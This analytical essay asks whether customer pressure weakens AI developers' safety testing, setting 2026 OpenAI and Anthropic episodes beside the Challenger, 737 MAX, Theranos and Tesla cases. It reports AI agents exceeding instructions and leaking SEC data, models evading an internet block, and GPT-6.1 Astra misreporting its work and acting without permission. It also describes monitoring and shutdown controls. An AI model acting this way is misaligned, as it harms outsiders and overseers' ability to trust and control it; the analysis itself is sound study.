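The public learned of the pause about halfway through it. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, connected it with a disclosure OpenAI had made hours earlier. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites, and in one case had posted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Lawmakers and technical experts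 were pressing developers to slow down, but President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

On September 28, OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. According to Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), the model could finish difficult tasks without help more often than earlier ones. But it was more deceptive with users than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

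OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 is one of the clearest cases of a developer refusing to release a model it could have sold. But business customers would probably have disliked the faults that led to the cancellation too. An insurer can't use a model that falsely claims to have read a medical report, or that pays a claim before anyone approves it. The insurer might have rejected GPT-6.1 after trying it on old disputes, or stopped using it after the first scandal. The cancellation shows that OpenAI would disappoint impatient customers to avoid giving them a bad model. The August slowdown is better evidence of whether OpenAI would also do so to protect people who aren't its customers, because it concerned attacks on outsiders.

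Canceling GPT-6.1 was also fairly cheap. Customers could already buy GPT-6 Astra, which did better on both tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a customer that needed something better waited at most about two months longer than planned. At $14 million a year, that delay would have cost the insurer at most about $2.3 million. Frequent releases leave less time to test each model, but they also make it easier to cancel one.

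In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model for the second time that summer, and Sam Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests (PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025)). OpenAI had little revenue at stake because it would not charge for using the model, and it could not withdraw the model once people had downloaded it. Both were reasons to wait, so the episode is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats the products it sells.

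### What the delays cost OpenAI

OpenAI said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Forlini that the computing used to investigate the July attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even $15 million was only about three hours of OpenAI's sales at the time. Monitoring is a larger and more lasting expense. OpenAI estimated that it adds about 20% to the computing the monitored models use.

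Neither figure includes OpenAI's lost customers or delayed sales. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a post in which OpenAI said that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground.

Its rival Anthropic didn't wait, releasing Opus 5 in late July and Fable 5.1 two days before Astra came out. In the earlier example, delaying was expensive for a developer that did it alone, because 1% of its large customers left each week.

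But OpenAI seems to have gained customers during these months, and its revenue was growing quickly before Astra went on sale. OpenAI might have grown faster without the delay, but if customers had been leaving at close to 1% a week because Astra was late, its revenue would probably have shown it.

Customers had little opportunity to object. OpenAI disclosed the two-week August pause after it ended and the September pause about halfway through. It had not given a public date for Astra, so customers couldn't accuse it of missing one. Forlini, Condon and Axios mention lawmakers, safety experts and the White House in their accounts of the pauses, but no customers asking OpenAI to hurry. Customers may have been patient, complained privately or not known they were waiting.

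OpenAI's staff may have mattered more. By mid-August, several of its senior safety staff had recently left, including Heidecke, who had defended its testing in 2025. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. A frontier developer that loses its researchers falls behind its rivals, so competition for staff can favor caution even when competition for customers doesn't.

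### Models that only staff can use

OpenAI published stricter rules on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has got online. It can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. In August, it aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes and give them another 30 to decide whether the alarm was false. These times aren't directly comparable, because the 35 seconds start only after the order to stop.

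OpenAI's models must now pass one review before staff can use them and another before customers can. OpenAI says these stricter requirements are slowing releases. In September it called for developers to write a structured safety argument before continuing any large reinforcement-learning run, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described fully rigorous arguments as an aspiration. OpenAI can also change its rules, and it began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August.

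Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal didn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

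If these employees are right about their companies' models, both developers were withholding the models that committed customers would most want to buy. That is evidence against the claim that customers get the releases they want. But a developer can still use an unreleased model for its own research, so it keeps some of the model's value. Customers may also press harder for a release once they know about these models. Axios didn't say how many employees shared these doubts, and safety researchers may be more worried than the managers who decide on releases.

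The greatest danger may also come before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, wrote in July that a clever model with bad aims would already do harm during training or internal tests. The attack on Hugging Face happened before any customer had the models involved. If Hobbhahn is right, customers do the most damage when they lead a developer to train its next model too quickly, even if the developer then tests that model carefully before selling it.

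### Stated causes, event by event

The causes in the table are those that the companies gave, unless it names someone else.

| Event | Stated cause | Commercial situation | Sign of customer influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o tested in about a week, 2024 | Staff blamed a fixed launch date | Google's conference was the next day; free users got the model | None |
| o3 tested in days, 2025 | Testers blamed competition | OpenAI was losing its share of business spending | Indirect, through fear of losing customers |
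| Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card, 2025 | Google said the card was coming; critics blamed rivalry | Google was promoting the model as the best yet | None |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, 2025 | A rival might release a dangerous model without similar safeguards | As for o3 | None |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Less careful developers might carry on | Its valuation and business sales were rising fast | None stated |
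| OpenAI slows Astra and pauses training, August 2026 | Cyber abilities and weak containment | Revenue was rising; it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares | Work on products continued |
| Second pause, September 2026 | Models had got around an internet block | GPT-6 Astra had just gone on sale | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra canceled, September 2026 | Deception and acting without permission | Customers could use GPT-6 Astra | Possibly toward caution |
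| OpenAI's new rules, November 2026 | Risks during training, internal use and release | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month | None |

Companies choose which reasons to give, and a developer would be embarrassed to write that it tested a model less because a large customer was in a hurry. Blaming a careless rival sounds more responsible. But Anthropic openly consulted businesses about its data-storage rule for Fable, so its silence about customers in the scaling policy is slightly more informative than it would be from a company that never mentioned them.

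Testers say that OpenAI hurried because of DeepSeek, which may mean that it feared losing customers. Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise depends less on customers. Even if no customer could leave, a careless developer could still build a dangerous model while Anthropic paused. But Anthropic would keep its revenue, so it would have less reason to fear losing its ability to do safety research.

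The order of events is harder to reconcile with the claim that customers pressure developers to release models. OpenAI was already testing models for only days in 2024 and 2025, when businesses spent much less on AI, and it held models back most often in 2026, when business spending was at its highest. One explanation is that the danger grew faster than demand, which would favor longer testing even if customers were impatient. A bad incident in July 2026 also gave OpenAI a real example of that danger.

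## Customers without an alternative, and a contract that penalised caution: the Space Shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX

AI developers rarely publish records of what customers asked for before a release, but inquiries into fatal aerospace accidents have obtained such records. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart just after launch on January 28, 1986, and its seven crew members died. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Customers had committed to both vehicles years before anyone knew how well they would work.

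Five questions make the two programs easier to compare with each other and with AI:

1. What had the buyers sunk into the product?
2. Could they leave?
3. Through what channel did their pressure reach the supplier?
4. Who held the safety gate?
5. What gave way?

### One launcher for every payload

On July 4, 1982, the day the Shuttle finished its test flights, President Reagan announced that it would be the country's primary launcher for military and civilian government missions. Companies also paid NASA to launch their satellites. NASA had promised to make spaceflight "routine and economical", which it could do only by flying often.

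The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported in 1986 that NASA had never provided the resources for the schedule it set. An early plan called for a flight every week. In 1985 NASA flew nine missions and projected 24 a year by 1990. The commission doubted that NASA could have flown the 15 scheduled for 1986.

Customers had spent years building satellites and space probes, some of which only the Shuttle could carry. A commercial satellite owner could switch to Europe's Ariane rocket, but a US agency with a large payload usually had no other launcher. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* quotes the commission's conclusion that relying on one launcher "created a relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate".

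The Space Shuttle's customers were locked in, and their dependence added to the pressure on NASA to fly, even though locked-in customers usually have little power over a supplier. If NASA had flown less often, it would have left military and scientific satellites on the ground and broken its promise of cheap, regular flights, though it would have lost few customers to a rival.

### What NASA's customers asked for

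Customers sometimes asked NASA to fly their satellites later, because the satellites weren't ready, they were short of money or their market had changed. NASA usually agreed, and it never charged the penalties it was entitled to. The commission listed eight customer requests among the significant schedule changes of 1985, and seven of those requests took a payload off a flight.

These requests still strained the program. When the owner of a Westar communications satellite asked to move its launch from December 1985 to March 1986, NASA had to rearrange the major payloads on four flights. Each change could force engineers to redo flight software, trajectories and crew plans. A major change five months before launch could raise the resources a flight needed by about 30%, and more than a fifth of major changes came later than that.

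NASA also put its customers first when it could have refused. After an engine shut down on the launch pad, NASA moved that flight's commercial payload to the next mission, replacing some of its own payloads. "We did not have to," said Harold Draughon, who managed mission planning at the Johnson Space Center. The change made the next three or four flights late.

According to the Presidential Commission, NASA's commitments to customers became a requirement to fly a certain number of missions each year, on time, and this requirement "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". The commission was more certain about the strain on the program's staff and equipment. The two simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. NASA had received only 65% of the spare parts it needed, so workers took parts from one Shuttle to repair another. Of the about 300 parts Challenger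 needed before its last mission, 45 came from other Shuttles.

Pressure to relax a safety requirement was easiest to see with Centaur, a booster that NASA planned to carry in the Shuttle's cargo bay. Two Centaurs were to send the Galileo and Ulysses probes toward Jupiter in May 1986. If NASA missed that date by much more than a month, the planets would not line up again for a year. Centaur's fuel was dangerous, and NASA had already granted several safety waivers. It had also approved safety improvements for a later military version but, in the rush, not for the first two boosters. After the accident, NASA set aside more than $75 million to add those improvements.

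The scientists had committed in advance, and a delay of a few weeks would have set them back a year. But they also needed a Shuttle that worked. After the accident, Galileo did not launch until October 1989.

### The decision to launch Challenger

The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Shuttle's booster rockets, advised against flying in the cold because they were worried about how the O-rings, rubber seals in the boosters' joints, would perform below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Thiokol's managers first supported them, then reversed the recommendation. The Presidential Commission concluded that the managers reversed it at the urging of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and to accommodate a major customer.

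That customer was NASA, which bought the boosters. The episode is the most direct evidence in the Shuttle case of a customer getting a supplier to withdraw a safety objection, but it doesn't involve the companies and agencies that had booked flights. The commission found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch, and everyone who played a key part in the decision denied under oath that anyone had.

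The NASA officials who made the final decision didn't know about Thiokol's first recommendation, or that its engineers still objected. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Better communication might therefore have saved the crew even with the same schedule.

The schedule made it harder to learn from earlier flights. NASA held its formal review of Challenger's readiness while the previous Shuttle mission was still in orbit. Inspectors found O-ring erosion in one of that mission's boosters, but they finished the inspection four days after the review. Marshall Space Flight Center had the information for a lower-level review the day before the launch, which was too late for the formal process.

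NASA itself was responsible for deciding whether the shuttle was safe to launch, but its safety staff had little to do with the decision to launch Challenger. The Presidential Commission found that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference with Thiokol, and that there was none on the team that made the main decisions during the countdown.

### Whether schedule pressure explains the accident

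The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that schedule pressure explains less than people think. By her account, NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to regard damage to the O-rings as normal. Although the design allowed for no erosion, when engineers found some, they analyzed it, decided that the seals still had a margin of safety and approved the next flight. Later damage was sometimes worse, but it never seemed much worse than what they had already accepted.

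Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She thought the managers had followed NASA's rules and believed the launch was an acceptable risk, and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to stay on schedule.

AmericaSpace's *Missed Warnings* (2018) describes decisions that could support either explanation. After a serious problem on a flight in April 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row. He could have been ignoring a safety rule to keep flying, but waivers were a normal part of NASA's procedures, and Vaughan treated them as evidence that managers were following the rules.

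The timing gives Vaughan's argument some support. Engineers first found O-ring erosion in November 1981, on the Shuttle's second test flight, a year before NASA carried its first commercial satellites. NASA also postponed Challenger's launch several times in January 1986, so its managers were willing to delay for dangers they recognized.

The two explanations are compatible, because a crowded schedule gives engineers less time to question something they have already accepted. But if Vaughan is right, flying less often might not have saved Challenger, because engineers no longer thought of erosion as a reason to stop and might have spent the extra time on other problems.

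### How American Airlines changed Boeing's plans

Boeing's customers had another supplier, Airbus. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its A320 with engines expected to be up to 15% more fuel-efficient. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees in January 2011 that Boeing would probably design a new small airplane instead of putting new engines on its 737. He said customers had trouble seeing why a re-engined airplane made sense.

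That spring, American Airlines' chief executive called Boeing's to say that American was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. American had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) says the call changed Boeing's plans. By August Boeing had decided to re-engine the 737 after all. An industry analyst estimated that re-engining would cost about $3 billion, compared with about $10 billion for a new airplane.

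The safety problem came from the promises Boeing made in order to keep customers like American. American had good reason to use its bargaining power, and asking for a more efficient airplane was not unsafe.

Airlines that flew the previous version, the 737 NG, had already paid to train their pilots on it. That training would be worth more if the pilots could also fly the new version, the 737 MAX, with little extra training. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, sorts training into levels from A to E. Pilots can complete a Level B course in a few hours on a computer or tablet. Level D generally requires a full-flight simulator, which costs millions of dollars, and the airline loses revenue while its pilots train.

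MAX simulators were also scarce. Even in January 2020, airlines and training centers had only 34 full-motion ones worldwide, and American Airlines had one for the 4,200 pilots who flew its 737s. Requiring simulator training could therefore have kept new aircraft out of service for months.

Airlines that already flew the 737 NG would find the MAX more attractive than Airbus's new airplane if the FAA required no more than Level B training, so Boeing made Level B one of its objectives in designing the MAX. Boeing accepted this account as true in the statement of facts included in its *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) with the Department of Justice.

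### The million-dollar clause

In a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, the MAX's first US customer, Boeing agreed to pay $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not, for any reason, fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. If the FAA required simulator training or more than ten hours of training, Boeing would also reimburse Southwest's direct training costs beyond ten hours. People often describe the contract slightly inaccurately, as promising Southwest a rebate of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training.

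The House Transportation Committee estimated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under this contract. That figure seems to include the 34 MAX aircraft Southwest already had, 246 on firm order, and 115 that it only had an option to buy. Without the options, the total would be $280 million. Boeing put the cost of simulator training for the MAX at $243.6 million, and the Department of Justice used that amount to set Boeing's fine.

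Boeing earned an estimated $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so a $1 million payment would have taken about 7% or 8% of that profit. Boeing would have lost all of the profit if the airline had bought an Airbus instead. The threat of losing sales was therefore probably a stronger reason to limit training than the clause was. The two executives who ran the MAX program also told the committee that they had been largely unaware of the contract.

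Boeing had also made the promise to customers other than Southwest. In March 2014 an employee worried about a proposed alert wrote that "we told all our customers MAX will only require up to Level B training." That July, Boeing announced that 737 NG pilots would not need a simulator course to fly the MAX. The FAA did not make even a provisional decision on training until August 2016.

By then a stricter decision would have embarrassed Boeing in front of all its customers. In 2014 the chief technical pilot, who led Boeing's dealings with the FAA on training, had written that he would be blamed for costing Boeing "tens of millions of dollars" if it lost Level B. After the provisional decision, Boeing gave his team an award.

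### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

The MAX's larger engines made its nose tend to rise during a sharp, high-speed turn that airliners don't normally make. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down automatically. Employees realized early on that MCAS could affect training. According to the House Transportation Committee, a June 2013 email about an internal meeting warned that calling it a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". Some employees proposed describing it as part of an older system instead.

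Boeing also had evidence that a failure of MCAS could be dangerous. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not report these findings to the FAA, although no rule required it to.

Two separate groups at the FAA decided whether the airplane was airworthy and how much training its pilots needed. In June 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS could operate only during a particular high-speed turn. Boeing later expanded the software to work at nearly all of the airplane's speeds, including those just after takeoff, and told the airworthiness group but not the training group.

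According to the statement of facts in the Department of Justice agreement, the chief technical pilot discovered the change while using a simulator in November 2016, three months after the provisional decision. He wrote to a fellow pilot that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither pilot corrected the FAA. Boeing twice asked the training group to remove MCAS from its report, saying that MCAS worked only outside normal flight. The group agreed, and airlines' manuals and training materials left MCAS out too. The training group did not learn how widely MCAS could operate until after the first crash.

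In both crashes, a faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. More training might have helped them, but a safer design could have depended less on their skill. MCAS relied on only one sensor at a time, and Boeing later changed it to use two. The committee found that the wish to avoid simulator training had also influenced the design. Boeing left out a backup system for measuring airspeed partly because it might have required such training.

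### How much of this was the customers' doing

The case against Boeing's management is less settled than the facts about MCAS. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. In 2021 the Justice Department said that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior management had not facilitated it. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. But the department found that Boeing had broken the earlier agreement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent fraud, and Boeing then admitted the facts again in the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025).

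The department could be right that few people deceived the FAA, and the committee could also be right about the pressure on them. Managers can make an outcome so important that employees hide bad news without being told to.

The MAX's former managers gave the committee another reason for limiting training: a pilot who flies both versions on the same day is safer if the two handle alike. That is a good reason to make the airplanes similar, but it doesn't justify hiding a difference from the people who set the training requirements.

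Some foreign airlines wanted to be more careful, and considered giving their pilots simulator training even after the FAA's decision. Boeing's chief technical pilot talked at least one of them out of it, and told a colleague in June 2017 that Lion Air might need a simulator "because of their own stupidity". The first MAX to crash was later one of Lion Air's. Boeing resisted these customers because it had promised so many airlines that simulator training was unnecessary.

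Airlines also lost far more from the grounding after the crashes than any training rule would have cost them. Southwest was reportedly losing $67,000 a day on each grounded MAX, so $1 million per aircraft would have covered about 15 days of those losses. The FAA grounded the MAX for more than 18 months. By the time of the House report, the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, about 78 times what it thought it had saved on simulator training.

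### The same questions for AI developers

| Question | Space Shuttle | 737 MAX | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What had buyers sunk? | Years of work on satellites and probes | Trained pilots and existing fleets | Layoffs, redesigned work and software built around models |
| Could they leave? | Government customers mostly could not | Yes, but switching was expensive | Many can, especially with new work |
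| How did pressure travel? | National policy and a full launch schedule | A threat to leave, sales promises and a contract | Mainly spending, complaints and investors |
| Who held the gate? | NASA | The FAA, relying on Boeing for information | Mostly the developers |
| What gave way? | Crew training, spare parts and time to study damage | Pilot training and honesty with the FAA | Data storage for a time; testing time, with competition the stated cause |

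The Boeing case is the better match for AI on the second question, because AI developers' business customers, like Boeing's, can often move to a rival. NASA is the better match on the fourth, because AI developers, like NASA, judge for themselves whether their products are safe enough, while Boeing needed a regulator's permission.

The training promise has a close parallel in AI. A company that has built its work around one model wants to adopt the next version without much retesting. If the developer added a safeguard that changed which requests the new model refused, or slowed it down, the insurer with no claims office would have to check its whole process again. A developer that had promised an easy upgrade would then have a reason to weaken the safeguard, or to describe a large change as a small one so that it needed less testing.

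No AI contract on the public record contains a penalty like Southwest's, but the earlier model of testing time can illustrate the effect one might have. When its customers are locked in, the hypothetical developer loses $20 million for each week of delay, and its best testing time is 16.1 weeks. Suppose 100 customers with as much at stake as the insurer had each negotiated full compensation for a late model, at about $270,000 a week per customer. Delay would then cost the developer about $47 million a week, and its best testing time would fall to 7.6 weeks, even though none of the customers could leave.

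Compensation for failure would instead encourage longer testing. Suppose an untested model would certainly have to be withdrawn for a year, and the developer also had to pay each of those customers $14 million for such a withdrawal. Its best testing time would rise again, to about 16.3 weeks. A contract is therefore most dangerous when it penalises the developer for being late but not for releasing a model it has to withdraw.

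Vaughan's argument applies to AI even without pressure from customers. Anthropic released Fable 5 after a tester had made progress toward a universal jailbreak. If a developer releases a model with a known weakness and nothing bad seems to happen, its staff may find it easier to accept the same weakness next time. Frequent releases could make this worse, as frequent launches did at NASA, if the developer approves one model before studying how people misused the last.

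Delays affect AI customers differently. A Shuttle could carry only a few payloads, so one customer's change of plan could disrupt several others. An AI developer can release a model to everyone at once, and a customer that isn't ready can wait. Customers that have bet on a new model can usually keep using the old one in the meantime. NASA's customers had no older Shuttle to use instead, and the fleet stayed grounded until September 1988.

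A developer can also correct its mistakes faster. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for every customer when the government ordered it to restrict access, whereas the FAA let airlines keep flying the MAX for more than four months after the first crash. But withdrawing a model doesn't undo an attack someone has already carried out with it.

The harm from an AI model would also not always be as easy to see. Everyone knew within hours that a MAX had crashed, and investigators could recover its flight data. But if someone used a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital might never learn which model had helped.

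## Products sold before they worked: Theranos and Tesla's self-driving package

The Shuttle and the 737 MAX could fly when customers began to use them, but Theranos, a blood-testing company, and the carmaker Tesla took customers' money for abilities their products didn't have yet. AI developers are in a similar position when companies bet on their next model. Theranos began testing patients before its device was ready. Tesla began selling its Full Self-Driving package in 2016, and ten years later some buyers were preparing to sue because their cars still couldn't drive themselves.

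### What Safeway and Walgreens committed

Medical laboratories usually test blood drawn from a vein. Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to test a few drops from a pricked finger instead, on a machine small enough to fit in a shop. In 2010 she and the company's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, began offering this service to the pharmacy chain Walgreens and the supermarket chain Safeway. Theranos said it could start testing in stores by the end of that year. But the machine, later called the miniLab, was not ready, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2018) against Holmes and the company. Walgreens signed a contract in July and Safeway in September.

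Safeway spent most of its money on its own buildings. *A Theranos Deal With Safeway Stores May be Falling Apart* (Roberts, 2015) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Safeway had spent some $350 million on clinics in more than 800 stores. Steve Burd, Safeway's former chief executive, later told a jury that the company had remodeled 969 stores and valued the deal at nearly $400 million, according to NBC Bay Area's *Safeway Ex-CEO Says Company Did ‘at Least 100 Hours' of Due Diligence*. By either account, Safeway spent roughly $400,000 a store. Theranos never tested a customer's blood in any of them. Safeway still got some value from the clinics, which it used mainly for flu shots and travel vaccines, according to RealClearHealth's *Safeway, Theranos Split after Deal Fizzles* (2015).

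Walgreens paid Theranos directly under a June 2012 contract, in which it agreed to an "innovation fee" of up to $100 million and a loan of another $40 million that could convert into shares. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Report and Recommendation*, which sets out the facts as Walgreens alleged them, adds that Theranos had to refund the fee within 180 days if Walgreens ended the contract for good cause. The two companies would start with a pilot program that had no fixed number of stores and no timetable for expansion. On paper, Walgreens was much freer to stop than Safeway was.

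### Why Walgreens didn't insist on a proper test

Walgreens paid researchers at Johns Hopkins University to test the Theranos device in 2011, but Theranos never delivered one to them. Theranos gave Walgreens a device directly, along with unusual blood tests whose results were hard to compare with those of other laboratories. Walgreens still signed the 2012 contract. Fortune (2016) took the details about the device and the blood tests from The Wall Street Journal.

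Walgreens executives put their doubts aside because they feared Theranos might sign with a rival drugstore chain, according to the Journal's reporting as summarized in *Walgreens’ Execs Ignored Doubts in Theranos’ Technology in Fear of Deal Crumbling* (Keown, 2016). Walgreens also had a privileged position to protect. Drug Store News describes its 2010 arrangement with Theranos as exclusive, presumably among pharmacies, since Safeway signed two months later. Walgreens' finance chief, Wade Miquelon, wrote that year that the company "may have found the lead pony", Quartz reports.

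Safeway ignored warnings too. When Holmes demonstrated the device to Safeway's board in March 2011, the device made a lot of noise and produced no result. In a trial on Safeway's own office staff, Theranos lost some samples, and Burd testified that some of the results "didn't make any sense".

Competition between buyers can therefore remove one check on a careless supplier. Walgreens had the money and the motive to test the device, just as the insurer could test a new model on old disputes. But Walgreens didn't insist on a test because it thought Theranos could go to another buyer. AI customers usually have less reason to worry about this, since a developer can sell the same model to all of them. But places in a restricted program like the one for Mythos are scarce, and a company that badly wants one may ask fewer questions.

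### The launch in September 2013

In 2011, Walgreens executives warned that Theranos might need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and a laboratory certificate for every store. Walgreens and Theranos then planned a launch that didn't have to wait for these safety checks. Staff would collect blood in the stores and send it to Theranos's own laboratories, and the machines would move into the stores only after regulators had approved them. Under this arrangement, nobody in a store could see which machine had tested a customer's blood.

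By the summer of 2013, Theranos was running out of money. It had no revenue in 2012 or 2013, and Walgreens had made its next payment conditional on a September launch. These details come from the U.S. Attorney's Office's account of the evidence at Holmes's trial, *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023). The miniLab still wasn't ready. The SEC alleged that in July, Holmes and Balwani told engineers to modify other manufacturers' machines to test blood from a finger. Those machines normally needed a larger sample from a vein. The Wall Street Journal reporter John Carreyrou later revealed that Theranos diluted its small samples to increase their volume, which made errors more likely.

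When the service opened, Theranos had not validated any test for patients on any version of its own device. Several scientists resigned before the launch because they thought the devices were too unreliable to use on patients. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Holmes responded to their concerns by saying she had "a promise to deliver to the customer" and little choice but to go ahead.

Theranos ran at most 12 kinds of test on the Edison, an older device of its own. It ran another 50 to 60 on the modified machines. For the remaining hundred or more, it used ordinary laboratory equipment or sent the blood to other companies. The SEC alleged that Walgreens knew none of this when it agreed, at the end of 2013, to pay part of the innovation fee early. That November, Theranos had about $15 million left and was spending up to $2 million a week, so it could have run out of cash within eight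 weeks.

Theranos gave some patients badly wrong results. It told one woman that she had HIV when she didn't, and it sent another, whose baby was healthy, results indicating that she would miscarry. In 2015, two years after the launch, federal inspectors arrived unannounced and found laboratory failures that put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025) notes that the quality-control failures affected both the Edison and the modified machines. Theranos eventually told Walgreens that it had voided the results of 31,000 of the chain's customers. According to Drug Store News, those customers were 11.3% of the total, which implies that about 274,000 people had used the service.

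### What customers' commitments added to the fraud

In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of the charges concerning patients. Customers' commitments can't explain why she began to deceive people. In April 2010, three months before Walgreens signed, she sent the company favorable reports on the technology after adding the logos of drug companies that had not approved the reports.

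Holmes's earlier lies also made it harder to postpone the launch, so part of what looks like pressure from Walgreens was pressure she had created herself. If she had told Walgreens in 2013 that the miniLab didn't work, she would have revealed that she had lied in 2010. OpenAI had nothing similar to hide, so it could cancel GPT-6.1 and explain why.

Theranos opened to the public at Walgreens, which still had money to pay and had tied that payment to a date, but never at Safeway, which had committed more than twice as much. Both retailers had signed in 2010 and waited nearly three years beyond the first promised date. Safeway was openly impatient. Burd sent Holmes an email with the subject "Becoming Discouraged", and in November 2012 he wrote that he felt like a jogger running in place at a stop light. Safeway's share price had fallen from $19 to $14 in the first seven months of that year,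 and Burd agreed in court that a launch would have raised it.

Two companies are a small sample, and Theranos may have preferred Walgreens because it had many more stores. But a plausible reason for the difference is that Safeway's empty clinics cost Theranos nothing, while missing a date at Walgreens would have cost it a payment it needed to survive. Suppliers may care less about a customer's losses than about the money that customer is still withholding.

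The refund clause should have made Theranos more careful, because Theranos would have owed Walgreens up to $100 million if a failure gave Walgreens good cause to leave. But a company can't refund money it has spent, and one about to go bankrupt has little to lose by taking a risk. Walgreens later sued for $140 million and settled for less than $30 million, according to Quartz. A court has since ordered Holmes and Balwani to pay the two retailers $54.5 million in restitution, Courthouse News reports.

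The largest AI developers face much less pressure of this kind. Anthropic has enough cash and credit to survive the next two months without any single customer's payment. A smaller developer that depended on one large contract could be in a position more like Theranos's.

Customers also affected what happened after the launch. Walgreens had bought a finger-prick service, so it counted how many patients still needed blood drawn from a vein. During 2014 Theranos kept promising to bring the share below 10%, but it never got below 40%. In August Walgreens cut its target for the following year from 500 stores to 200. This was a reasonable response to a supplier that wasn't delivering, but Walgreens was unknowingly pressing Theranos to use what was probably the more dangerous method, since blood from a vein could be tested on an unmodified commercial machine. Anthropic's customers could likewise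 count how often Fable refused a question, but not how many dangerous questions its filters missed.

The arrangement ended only after outsiders scrutinized Theranos. Carreyrou's first article appeared in October 2015. Walgreens formally accused Theranos of breaking the contract on January 28, 2016, three days after the inspectors sent Theranos their findings, and ended the partnership in June. Theranos in turn accused Walgreens of breaking the contract by failing to open more testing centers, although regulators by then considered the service dangerous.

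### What Tesla's buyers paid for

From October 2016 to August 2024, Tesla's website claimed that its cars had the hardware for full self-driving, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Buyers could pay thousands of dollars for the Full Self-Driving package and wait for Tesla to add the promised abilities through software updates. The package's US price peaked at $15,000 in 2022.

Engineers grade automated driving from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake, but the driver must watch the road at all times. From Level 3 upward, the car does at least some of the driving entirely by itself. The law blog post *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025) points out that by August 2025 Tesla had not applied to deploy cars at Level 3 or above in California, a necessary step toward approval there. The software it had given its customers was Level 2.

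Tesla released that software in stages. In October 2020 it gave a small group of owners a test version that could drive on city streets. A year later it began giving it to other owners whose safe-driving scores were high enough. In November 2022 it dropped the score requirement and made the software available to everyone in the United States and Canada who had bought the package.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, doesn't approve new cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal standards, and NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds a danger later. In February 2022 the agency announced a recall of nearly 54,000 Teslas whose software let them roll slowly through stop signs. Tesla had designed this behavior, so longer testing might not have changed it. In February 2023, less than three months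 after the wide release, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because the software could break traffic laws at intersections or exceed speed limits. Tesla fixed both problems with software updates.

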